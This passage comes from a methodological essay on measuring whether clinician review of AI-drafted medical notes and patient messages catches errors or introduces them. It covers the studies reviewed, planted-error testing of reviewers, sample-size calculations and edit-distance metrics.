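β is the average review effect, uᵢ is the difference between clinician i's effect and that average, and vⱼ is the corresponding difference for output j. Separating vⱼ from the error requires more than one clinician to review the same output. The spread of the u values is worth reporting because a β near zero could mean that review changes nothing, or that half the clinicians improve the outputs and half make them worse.

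Multi-arm studies use similar models. Everett and colleagues modelled each score as the sum of an effect for the arm, an effect for the case and a random effect for the clinician. They had only six cases and estimated a separate effect for each, so their results strictly apply to those six. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases and treated both cases and clinicians as random samples, which makes it more reasonable to expect similar results with other cases of the same kind.

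### Physicians editing an AI's notes

Of the studies here, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* comes closest to a paired test of sign-off. It tested Google's g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice during the interview. The system drafts a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, as well as a message to the patient that a physician must approve before it is sent.

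Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same rules as g-AMIE and produced the same documents. Twenty physicians with more experience then acted as overseers, who could read the transcript, edit the note and message, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written the draft. A separate group of physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

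The overseers' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved diagnostic quality in 4 of 60 scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and did neither in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. This is no evidence of benefit and borderline evidence of harm, made a little weaker because each overseer handled several scenarios.

The same overseers improved notes written by people more often. Their edits raised diagnostic quality in 12 of 60 scenarios for early-career physicians' notes and 10 of 60 for nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' notes, compared with 4 of 60 for g-AMIE's. Diagnostic quality tended to rise after edits to the human notes and to fall after edits to g-AMIE's.

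The overseers were able to improve diagnoses, since they improved their colleagues'. Open distrust of AI is also unlikely to explain the difference, because they weren't told which notes came from an AI, though some may have guessed because g-AMIE's were much longer. The simplest explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so the overseers had fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good diagnosis worse.

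The study also suggests regression towards the mean as a possible explanation for the lower scores after editing. A draft that gets a very high rating has usually had some luck with its rater, so a second rating will tend to be lower even if the draft is unchanged. Evaluators can check for this by having raters score some unedited drafts twice. If those scores fall as much as the scores of edited drafts, the edits didn't cause the drop.

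The overseers themselves saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, averaged across all three kinds of author. For g-AMIE's notes, they saw such a reason most often in the plan, at 50%. However, the independent raters thought the overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

Many of the edits to g-AMIE's notes only made them shorter, for example by deleting the reasoning behind the diagnoses. More valuably, the overseers consistently corrected made-up details and often added advice to seek more urgent care. Their edits also improved the follow-up recommendations but generally made the choice of tests worse. A score for diagnosis alone doesn't measure some of these benefits. If the errors that the overseers caught were more dangerous than the ones they introduced, review could still come out ahead in the net-value formula.

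Other reasons for caution are that the overseers had no special training and couldn't contact the patient themselves. They may also have edited notes for billing or record-keeping, which the raters wouldn't have rewarded. Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Physicians would therefore save time even if their review added nothing, but that is a reason to use the AI rather than to review its output.

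### The same system with real patients

Google has since tested a related version of AMIE in a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit, and the researchers analysed the 98 who then saw a clinician. The clinicians received the chat transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers hid from clinicians and patients.

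Evaluators who didn't know the source compared AMIE's hidden plans with the clinicians' own. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. Clinicians might therefore add value in these two areas, although they had met the patients while AMIE had only the chat. The study did not test sign-off, because no clinician approved or corrected AMIE's output.

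AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but this figure may overstate its accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Many of those diagnoses were the judgement of the clinician who saw the patient and could have read AMIE's list first, so this is a milder case of the biased answer key described earlier.

Physicians also watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger. They never had to stop one, but they spoke up on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. One correction in 100 chats is a low yield for a full-time observer, but the observers were there to prevent serious harm, and 100 chats are far too few to show how often that would happen.

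### Trials with clinicians, AI and both

In the best-known multi-arm trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians, some of whom were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, far higher than the physicians who used it. The usual explanation was that the physicians were inexperienced with AI, and Everett and colleagues report that 32% of them had never used generative AI before.

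The same year, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that the JAMA essay relies on. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Only some of the experiments were medical, so a hospital can't tell from the meta-analysis which case applies to it. It has to find out how accurate its own AI and clinicians are.

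Everett and colleagues tested whether a better way for clinicians and AI to work together would close the gap in the GPT-4 trial. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 new clinicians. Their version of GPT-4 compared its own analysis with the clinician's, criticised both, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before answering, and others answered first and revised their answers after seeing it.

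Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first opinion. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The redesign, and perhaps the clinicians' greater experience with AI, removed most of the shortfall, but clinicians still showed no sign of improving on the AI. But the AI-alone arm contained only 30 answers, five for each case, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of a few points in either direction.

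When clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Here the AI was checking the clinician's work, which is the reverse of sign-off, so these numbers don't measure the catch rate and damage rate of clinician review.

Wu and colleagues used harder and more realistic cases. Their NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases based on real electronic consultations, in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice, plus variants of each case. Specialists rated a long list of possible actions for every case by how much good or harm each would do. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for two cases without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window and two with any resources they liked.

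Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm without it, but still lower than leading models working alone. The chat transcripts help explain this gap, because they show that physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

The physicians also had good ideas that the assistant lacked. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant as they had used it. This is a calculation made afterwards, and no physician worked that way. But it is the best evidence in these trials that a clinician and an AI make different mistakes, which is necessary for review to add value.

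The most recent of these studies, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026), also had the fewest participants. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios, with one physician per scenario. Right after submitting a plan, the physician saw an AI's recommendation and could revise. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The plan's rating improved in 51 scenarios and got worse in 6.

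The paper's validation data include the AI's own score, which its main figures omit. The same automated grader judged that 163 of the 200 standalone AI plans (81.5%) followed the guidelines. If these were the plans the physicians saw, copying the AI's plan every time would have raised their score by 11.5 points. But they would also have accepted some bad advice. In one scenario, the AI recommended starting thyroid medication before a confirmatory test, and the physician rightly refused.

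| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, 2024 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bergamaschi and colleagues (plans that followed guidelines) | 50.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |

The order is the same in each row, but the size of the gap is not reliable. In the last study, Gemini models wrote the scenarios, gave the advice and graded the answers, which could favour plans that resemble Gemini's. The study also had no group that revised its plans without AI, so part of the physicians' improvement may have come from taking a second look. With only nine physicians, a few unusually stubborn or trusting ones could change the result.

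### A screening study in which radiologists added something

Breast screening allows a cleaner comparison, because several readers can judge the same image independently. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023), Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Based on these readings, the AI alone would have found 246 cancers, two radiologists 250, and the AI plus one radiologist 261.

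A radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, or nearly 3 more for every 10,000 women. The radiologist improved accuracy even though the AI alone was about as good as two radiologists.

Two features of the study explain much of the gain, and both are usually missing when a clinician signs off on an AI's output. The radiologist and the AI read the images separately, so the AI's answer couldn't sway the radiologist. A flag from either reader also sent the case to a discussion, so a second reader could catch cancers the first had missed but couldn't overrule the first reader's flag. Such a rule also produces more false alarms. Radiologists in the discussion made the final decision to call a woman back, so even the "AI alone" result relied on people to filter the cases the AI flagged.

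A hospital with a similar task might do better to ask the clinician for an independent opinion than for approval of the AI's. For a drafted message or note, however, an independent opinion would mean writing the whole thing again, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

### Advice is different from a finished draft

Apart from the g-AMIE study and the screening study, these comparisons gave clinicians an AI adviser. They don't establish that sign-off also worsens a good AI's results, because a physician who leaves a finished draft unchanged keeps all the AI's suggestions, whereas one who ignores an adviser loses them.

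Suppose an AI proposes ten useful actions and a busy physician pays attention to six. If the physician writes the plan with the AI as an adviser, the other four are left out, whereas if the AI drafts the plan, all ten stay unless the physician deletes some. Much of the shortfall in NOHARM seems to have come from suggestions that physicians never copied into their plans, which signing off on an AI draft would have kept by default. Adviser trials therefore probably exaggerate how much review harms good outputs.

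Adviser trials may also make reviewers look more diligent than they are. Every participant had to give an answer, and in several arms they did so before seeing the AI's. A clinician with 60 drafts to sign can approve them all without forming any opinion. Adviser trials can't detect this failure, so they probably overstate the catch rate too. The two biases affect different terms of the formula, so no simple correction can turn an adviser trial into an estimate of the review effect.

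The AI's answer may also change when it is given the clinician's. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers. In a sample of cases, the list it produced for the independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the system had been given them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't.

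*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published hospital cases. Adding a clinician's list that left out the true diagnosis made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include it. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for one setting of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Adding an expert's list that contained the true diagnosis raised the average rate by 20.4 points, although some of that gain surely came from the models repeating the list.

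In a chat, a clinician can make the AI's advice worse before deciding whether to follow it. This can't happen with a draft that is complete before the clinician opens it, unless the clinician then asks the AI to revise it. An evaluator should therefore save the first version and compare the signed text with it.

Wu and colleagues did test review of finished outputs, but with AI reviewers, by having one model revise another's plan. Review didn't always improve the plans. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and were larger when a different model reviewed the plan than when a model reviewed its own. Human reviewers may not follow the same pattern, but we would expect them to if a reviewer has to be good at the task and also make different mistakes from the author.

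The g-AMIE study is the only one of these in which clinicians edited and approved a complete draft, and their edits harmed the diagnosis more often than they helped. The adviser format therefore probably doesn't fully explain the poor results in the other studies. But g-AMIE was a single simulation in which 20 overseers used an unfamiliar tool.

### Why a clinic may give a different answer

Written cases leave out much of what a clinician contributes, because somebody has already asked the right questions, examined the patient and picked out the relevant findings. The remaining task is to reason from the text, which is what language models do best. A reviewer in a clinic may have noticed that the patient was short of breath on the way in, or may know that the patient can't afford the drug. If the AI doesn't have access to such facts in the clinic, an evaluation based on text alone will underestimate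 the value of review.

This advantage shrinks when the reviewer has never met the patient. A doctor who signs off on messages from a shared inbox has roughly the same information as the AI, so written cases are a fairer test of that job than of an ordinary visit.

Scoring can also put clinicians at a disadvantage. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that their scale penalises missing steps more than unnecessary tests and referrals. This favours an AI that lists every conceivable precaution over physicians, who tend to write down the next few things that matter. NOHARM's specialists likewise rated harm to the patient but not expense. Brodeur and colleagues found that clinicians' plans were better on practicality and cost, so an evaluator should score these separately. Otherwise, a clinician who removes unnecessary blood tests from an AI's plan may appear to have made it worse.

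The kind of case also matters. More than half of the scenarios in the nine-physician study involved hospital or specialist care. On specialist cases, the physicians' plans followed the guidelines only 30.2% of the time without AI advice and twice as often with it. On clinic cases, which are their normal work, AI advice raised the rate from about 61% to about 74%. Reviewers probably catch fewer errors outside their own field, so a generalist is likely to check a cardiology recommendation less well than a cardiologist would.

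The models in these studies are out of date too. The 2024 trial used GPT-4, and g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven newer Gemini models without extra tools, and the share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 71.6% for the weakest to 83.1% for the latest. That leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch. Clinicians have also changed. Only 8% of the participants in the 70-clinician trial had never used generative AI. Clinicians may now be better at spotting its typical mistakes, or more inclined to trust it, but these studies don't show which.

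A paired comparison on a hospital's own outputs avoids most of these problems, because it uses the hospital's current AI, its real patients and the clinicians who sign the drafts. But it won't include enough errors to reliably measure how often clinicians catch them. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a sample of 500 drafts will contain only about 10 wrong ones.

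## Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them

Planting errors is quicker than collecting naturally occurring ones. At an error rate of 2%, a hospital would need about 5,000 drafts to get 100 wrong ones, and would then have to pay raters to find them. With planted errors, the evaluator already knows where each one is and can measure the catch rate directly.

### How to run the test

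1. List the kinds of mistake the AI really makes and how common each one is.
2. Take drafts that independent raters have judged right, and put one mistake into each of some of them.
3. Ask clinicians who didn't write the mistakes whether they look real, and how much harm each would do.
4. Mix the altered drafts with untouched ones, so that no reviewer sees both versions of the same draft.
5. Write down, for each mistake, what the final text must say to count as a catch.
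6. Let clinicians review the drafts in their usual way, and have raters who don't know which ones were altered score the final texts.

Published audits are a good source of errors to plant. In *One note in three*, 31.3% of 565 AI scribe notes contained at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none was possible. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 types of error for messages, based on 1,000 exchanges from Stanford. A physician then checked 100 further drafts, half of them chosen because an AI checker had flagged a problem, and found errors of clinical reasoning in 54 and problems of communication in 16. A test of message review should therefore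 include more errors of clinical reasoning than of communication.

It is harder to say how common each kind of mistake is. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier scribe audits but only 23.1% in *One note in three*. Differences in the audits' strictness could explain much of that gap. In *One note in three*, giving the same AI checker a lenient instruction instead of a strict one raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital should base its mix of planted errors on an audit of its own AI's drafts rather than a log of errors that clinicians have corrected, because the log includes only errors that clinicians can catch.

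Planting exactly one error in a draft takes care. The rules in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) require a checker to list every difference between the original and altered drafts, and to reject the altered draft if it contains more than one clinical error. If the draft mentions a dose twice, both mentions have to change, or the contradiction will reveal the error. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) also rules out edits that only change the wording, such as replacing "normal" with "unremarkable".

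Omissions are the hardest errors to plant. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. A realistic test should therefore include partial omissions, such as an allergy that is missing from the allergy list but still mentioned in the history.

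People who write errors for these tests can be poor judges of how much the errors matter. *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark of radiology reports, planted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists who hadn't seen the plan graded 71% of the invented findings insignificant. If a hospital plants errors like those, a low catch rate may only mean that reviewers reasonably ignored unimportant errors.

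The evaluator should also grade how harmful each error is separately from how obvious it is. A reviewer can miss a tenfold overdose in a long medication list but easily spot a harmless misspelled name. The planted errors should include some of each combination of harm and obviousness.

If every draft contains planted errors, a reviewer who changes everything will appear to catch them all, so the test also needs drafts without planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell from the score how many sound passages that reviewer also criticised. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a better design, with one clean copy of each paper alongside three altered ones.

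The rule for what counts as a catch needs to be specific. Suppose a patient writes that one calf is swollen and painful after a long flight, and the altered draft suggests rest and a cold pack. The rule might require the final reply to tell the patient to be seen that day. A reply that only adds "call us if it gets worse" would then count as a miss, even though the clinician noticed something. A clinician who discards the draft and phones the patient has caught the error, so the test needs a way to record that too.

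### Four errors in 18 messages

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a test of this kind in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
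- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by 13 to 15 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four.

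Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An evaluator who counted every edited draft as a catch would have put the catch rate at 55% to 65%, when it was at most 35%.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that surveyed its clinicians instead of testing them would have concluded that there was no problem.

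Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. AI judges are much worse at catching omissions, so human reviewers may have an advantage over automated ones there. But the comparison is based on only four errors, so the evidence is very weak.

The small number of errors is the study's main weakness. The missed ketoacidosis, which could kill a child, counts as much towards the average as the typo, which might be harmless. The main outcome also covered only the four drafts with errors. Anybody repeating the study should also score the edits to the other 14, to show how often physicians make a good reply worse.

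Other investigators have planted errors in AI advice, with similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. Training may also reduce it, but did not remove it in a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

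### Testing with omissions that are already there

Studies can also use mistakes that the AI made itself instead of planting errors. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE* while testing software that flags likely errors in medical summaries. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries, marking important passages of the source that the summary had left out and editing the summary. Another AI model had already listed the omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered. About half the reviews included the software's flags.

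| Share of listed omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Marked by the clinician or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Average minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 79.0% counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag, so it doesn't measure how many omissions clinicians caught. Clinicians marked only about half of the flagged passages themselves. The rise from 50.4% to 60.3% is the better measure of whether flags helped them notice omissions, but it was not statistically significant. In an AI check of the edited summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. So there is no good evidence yet that the flags improved the final text.

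Even the 50.4% is probably an overestimate, because the clinicians were co-authors of the paper, had been asked to look for missing content and spent more than 11 minutes on each document. They disagreed with the answer key about what was important: they marked about 33 passages per document, and only about 15% of those were on the AI's list of omissions. Planted errors avoid this disagreement, because nobody disputes that the mistake is there.

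The spread between clinicians may be more useful than the average. Without flags, one clinician found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third only 20%. If a hospital's reviewers vary this much, whether an error reaches the patient depends largely on which of them checks the output.

### Simulation or live work?

In a simulation, clinicians review invented cases in a separate copy of the software. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated environment for early tests of AI messaging tools, because connecting them to live records can put patients and data at risk. A simulation also lets every clinician see the same drafts. But clinicians know it is a test, and no real patients are waiting.

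In live seeding, the evaluator slips test cases into ordinary work. The best medical precedent comes from breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss cancers. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with known cancers and 50 without, to the daily screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in one session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

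The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in live work but only 12% in the laboratory. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in live work when they read them in the laboratory, so those tumours were detectable with enough attention. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in live work (20%), but the difference was not significant.

The two settings differed in other ways besides rarity, as noted in the study, but the combined difference is what matters to a hospital. If message review follows the same pattern as mammography, reviewers who miss 12% of planted errors in a simulation may miss 30% in a clinic.

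### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Some reviewers will approve the planted errors, so the safeguard can't depend on them. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names, birth dates and identifying numbers, and blocked the test cases from official interpretation. The software revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report.

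A similar barrier for messages would start with a fictitious patient who has no real phone number, address or portal account. A hidden tag would make the messaging, pharmacy, laboratory and billing systems reject anything attached to that record. When the clinician signs, the software would save the text for scoring, send nothing and display a notice that the case was a test. Somebody outside the clinical team should account for every planted item each day. Before planting any errors, the hospital should run harmless test messages through the whole system and confirm that none gets out.

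Altering a real patient's draft instead is much more dangerous, even if the signed version is held back, because a clinician who reads an invented potassium result under a real patient's name might phone the patient or the pharmacy before signing. The clinician might also remember the false result at the next visit.

Fictitious patients work best where reviewers don't know their patients, such as in a shared inbox or a radiology queue. A family doctor will notice an unfamiliar name, so simulation may be the only safe option for doctors who review drafts about their own patients.

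### Consent and the use of scores

All 14 radiologists in the mammography study gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. A hospital can do the same by telling clinicians that test cases will appear over the next few months, without saying which ones or when. Secret testing might give a slightly more natural result, but staff would be right to resent it, and they would probably find out the first time a test case was revealed.

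Deciding who sees the scores is more difficult. Many countries require airports to project images of guns, bombs and knives onto X-rays of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the aim is partly to keep screeners alert and partly to identify those who perform poorly.

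Hospitals should be wary of using planted errors to judge individual clinicians, because each clinician will see too few of them for a reliable measurement. A clinician who catches 60% of errors on average will catch two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time, so discipline based on these results would depend largely on chance. It would also give clinicians a reason to change anything that looks slightly suspicious, which raises the damage rate. It is better to tell clinicians privately what they missed and report only group results to managers.

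Raj Ratwani, a co-author of the message study, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* that the point was that people are generally bad at vigilance tasks, not "aha, physician, we got you!" Ratwani also says that physicians miss the error 75% of the time, which matches the result for the ketoacidosis message but is higher than the average of about two-thirds.

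Somebody also has to make sure the test results are complete and reliable. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that some American airports had failed to report screener test results between 2009 and 2014. The security agency had also judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable. If a large agency with a legal duty to test its screeners can end up with unusable results, a busy hospital easily could too.

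### What distorts the catch rate

The mammography results suggest that reviewers catch more errors when errors are common. In the message study, 4 of 18 drafts (22%) were wrong, and in the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If a hospital's AI makes serious errors in 2% of drafts, its reviewers will probably be less alert than the participants in either study.

Realistic error rates are hard to achieve in a simulation. A clinician would have to read 500 drafts to see five errors planted at a rate of one per 100, which would take almost 17 hours at two minutes per draft. In live work, a clinician who signs 60 drafts a day gets through 500 in less than two working weeks anyway. If the AI is already wrong 2% of the time, planting one extra error per 100 drafts raises the total to about 3%, an increase reviewers are unlikely to notice.

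Another problem is that planted errors can look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes have visual artefacts or appear in implausible places. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts will score well but might still miss a real bomb. A sentence planted in a medical note can also stand out if its style doesn't match the rest. One way to check is to show clinicians a mixture of real AI errors and planted ones and ask which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors need to be more realistic.

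Telling clinicians about a test will probably make them somewhat more careful. In one classification experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't been warned, though these are self-reports rather than catch rates. A longer live study should reduce this extra care, since few people can stay on guard for six months.

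The evidence that permanent seeding improves review by keeping reviewers alert is weaker than it seems. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added known cases to simulated breast screening in two laboratory experiments. In the first, the added cases changed how readily people reported a tumour, but neither experiment showed convincingly that people got better at telling tumours from normal tissue. If clinicians respond to planted errors in the same way, they will fix more wrong drafts but also introduce errors into more correct ones.

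A test session without the usual time pressure can be misleading, because clinicians will catch more errors in a quiet conference room than at the end of a shift. The US health research agency AHRQ also links time pressure to automation bias. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation said they verified 70% of its text on average. The survey couldn't show whether they were skimming the safe parts or simply trusting the AI, but planted errors can. Clinicians who skim selectively should catch most of the dangerous errors and miss mainly trivial ones, whereas complacent clinicians will miss both.

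### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. If the results are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

Allowing for the intraclass correlation, ρ, widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of planted errors per clinician. If 20 clinicians see five errors each and ρ is 0.2, the factor is √1.8, or 1.34, and the interval becomes about ±13 points. The same 100 errors can give quite different precision depending on how many people review them:

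| Clinicians | Errors each | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±10 points |
| 20 | 5 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 10 | ±16 points |

An interval of ±5 points would take about 660 reviews of planted errors. At five per clinician, that means more than 130 clinicians, so most hospitals will have to accept a rough estimate.

A rough estimate can still be useful. Biro and colleagues tested 20 physicians on four errors each, for a total of 80 reviews. If ρ was also 0.2 in that study, the interval around their catch rate of one-third is about ±13 points. The whole interval is below 50%, so these physicians and others like them would probably miss most of these errors.

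That conclusion applies only to those four errors. To learn about other errors, a hospital should write many different ones and give each to a few clinicians.

A hundred untouched drafts are too few to measure how often clinicians spoil correct outputs. If clinicians spoil 1% of them, the sample will contain about one spoiled draft, and finding none would still be compatible with a rate of 3%. Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent drafts. A hospital can get these more easily from its ordinary signed outputs, using the paired comparison, and save the planted errors for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes.

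### Why the catch rate isn't the value of review

The catch rate is only one term of the net-value formula. The table shows the net reduction in wrong outputs per 1,000 when clinicians catch 60% of errors, counting all errors equally and ignoring the time review takes. Negative numbers mean that review adds more errors than it removes.

| AI error rate | Damage rate 1% | Damage rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
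| 7% | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| 2% | 2.2 | −7.6 |
| 0.5% | −7.0 | −16.9 |

The same reviewers could prevent 33 errors per 1,000 outputs or add 17, depending on how often the AI makes errors. Planting errors doesn't measure that rate, because the evaluator chooses how many to plant. Measuring it requires an audit of unaltered outputs.

The overall catch rate also depends on which kinds of error the evaluator plants. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong doses and 30% of omissions. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the overall catch rate is 55%. If four out of five real errors are omissions, the rate in practice is 40%. The evaluator should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of error and weight it by how often the AI makes that error and how much harm it does. Studies of naturally occurring errors, like the one in Kenya where clinicians didn't act on 42% of potentially harmful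 AI advice, capture the real mix without weighting.

At an AI error rate of 2% and a damage rate of 1%, a catch rate of 60% ± 13 points means that review prevents between 9.4 and 14.6 errors per 1,000 outputs and introduces 9.8. The net effect could therefore range from 4.8 fewer errors to 0.4 more. In this case, a test with 100 planted errors and 20 clinicians can't show whether review helps, even if the hospital knows the other two rates exactly.

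## Measuring how much clinicians change AI drafts

If a hospital saves each AI draft along with the text the clinician signed, a computer can count the changes without raters or planted errors. This makes editing the easiest part of review to measure. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and listed edit distance and message length as common metrics. However, a count of edits doesn't distinguish a corrected overdose from a friendlier greeting.

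### Counting the edits

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. The edits can be counted in characters, including spaces and punctuation, or in whole words, so that swapping one long drug name for another is a single edit.

Suppose an AI drafts the reply "Take 5 mg once a day. Let us know if you have questions," but the right dose is 50 mg. A clinician can correct the dose by adding one zero. One who misses the error might still change more of the text by rewriting the last sentence as "Please let us know if you have any further questions."

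Long texts collect more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide by length to get a normalised edit distance. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, divided the character edits by the length of the longer version, which gives these results for the example:

| Change | Character edits | Word edits (ignoring capitals) | Normalised distance (characters) |
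|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the dose | 1 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Rewording the closing line | 20 | 3 | 26.7% |

The correction prevents a tenfold underdose, but the new closing line, which doesn't affect the patient's treatment, scores about 15 times as high.

Other studies use different denominators. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the software vendor divided word edits by the number of words in the final note. If a clinician cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words, that formula gives 200%, while dividing by the longer version gives 67%. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* divides the number of corrected words by the minutes of consultation. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

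Small and colleagues also measured semantic change. They used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart the two lists were. This measure is less affected by rewording, but two notes that differ only in a dose would probably still score as almost identical.

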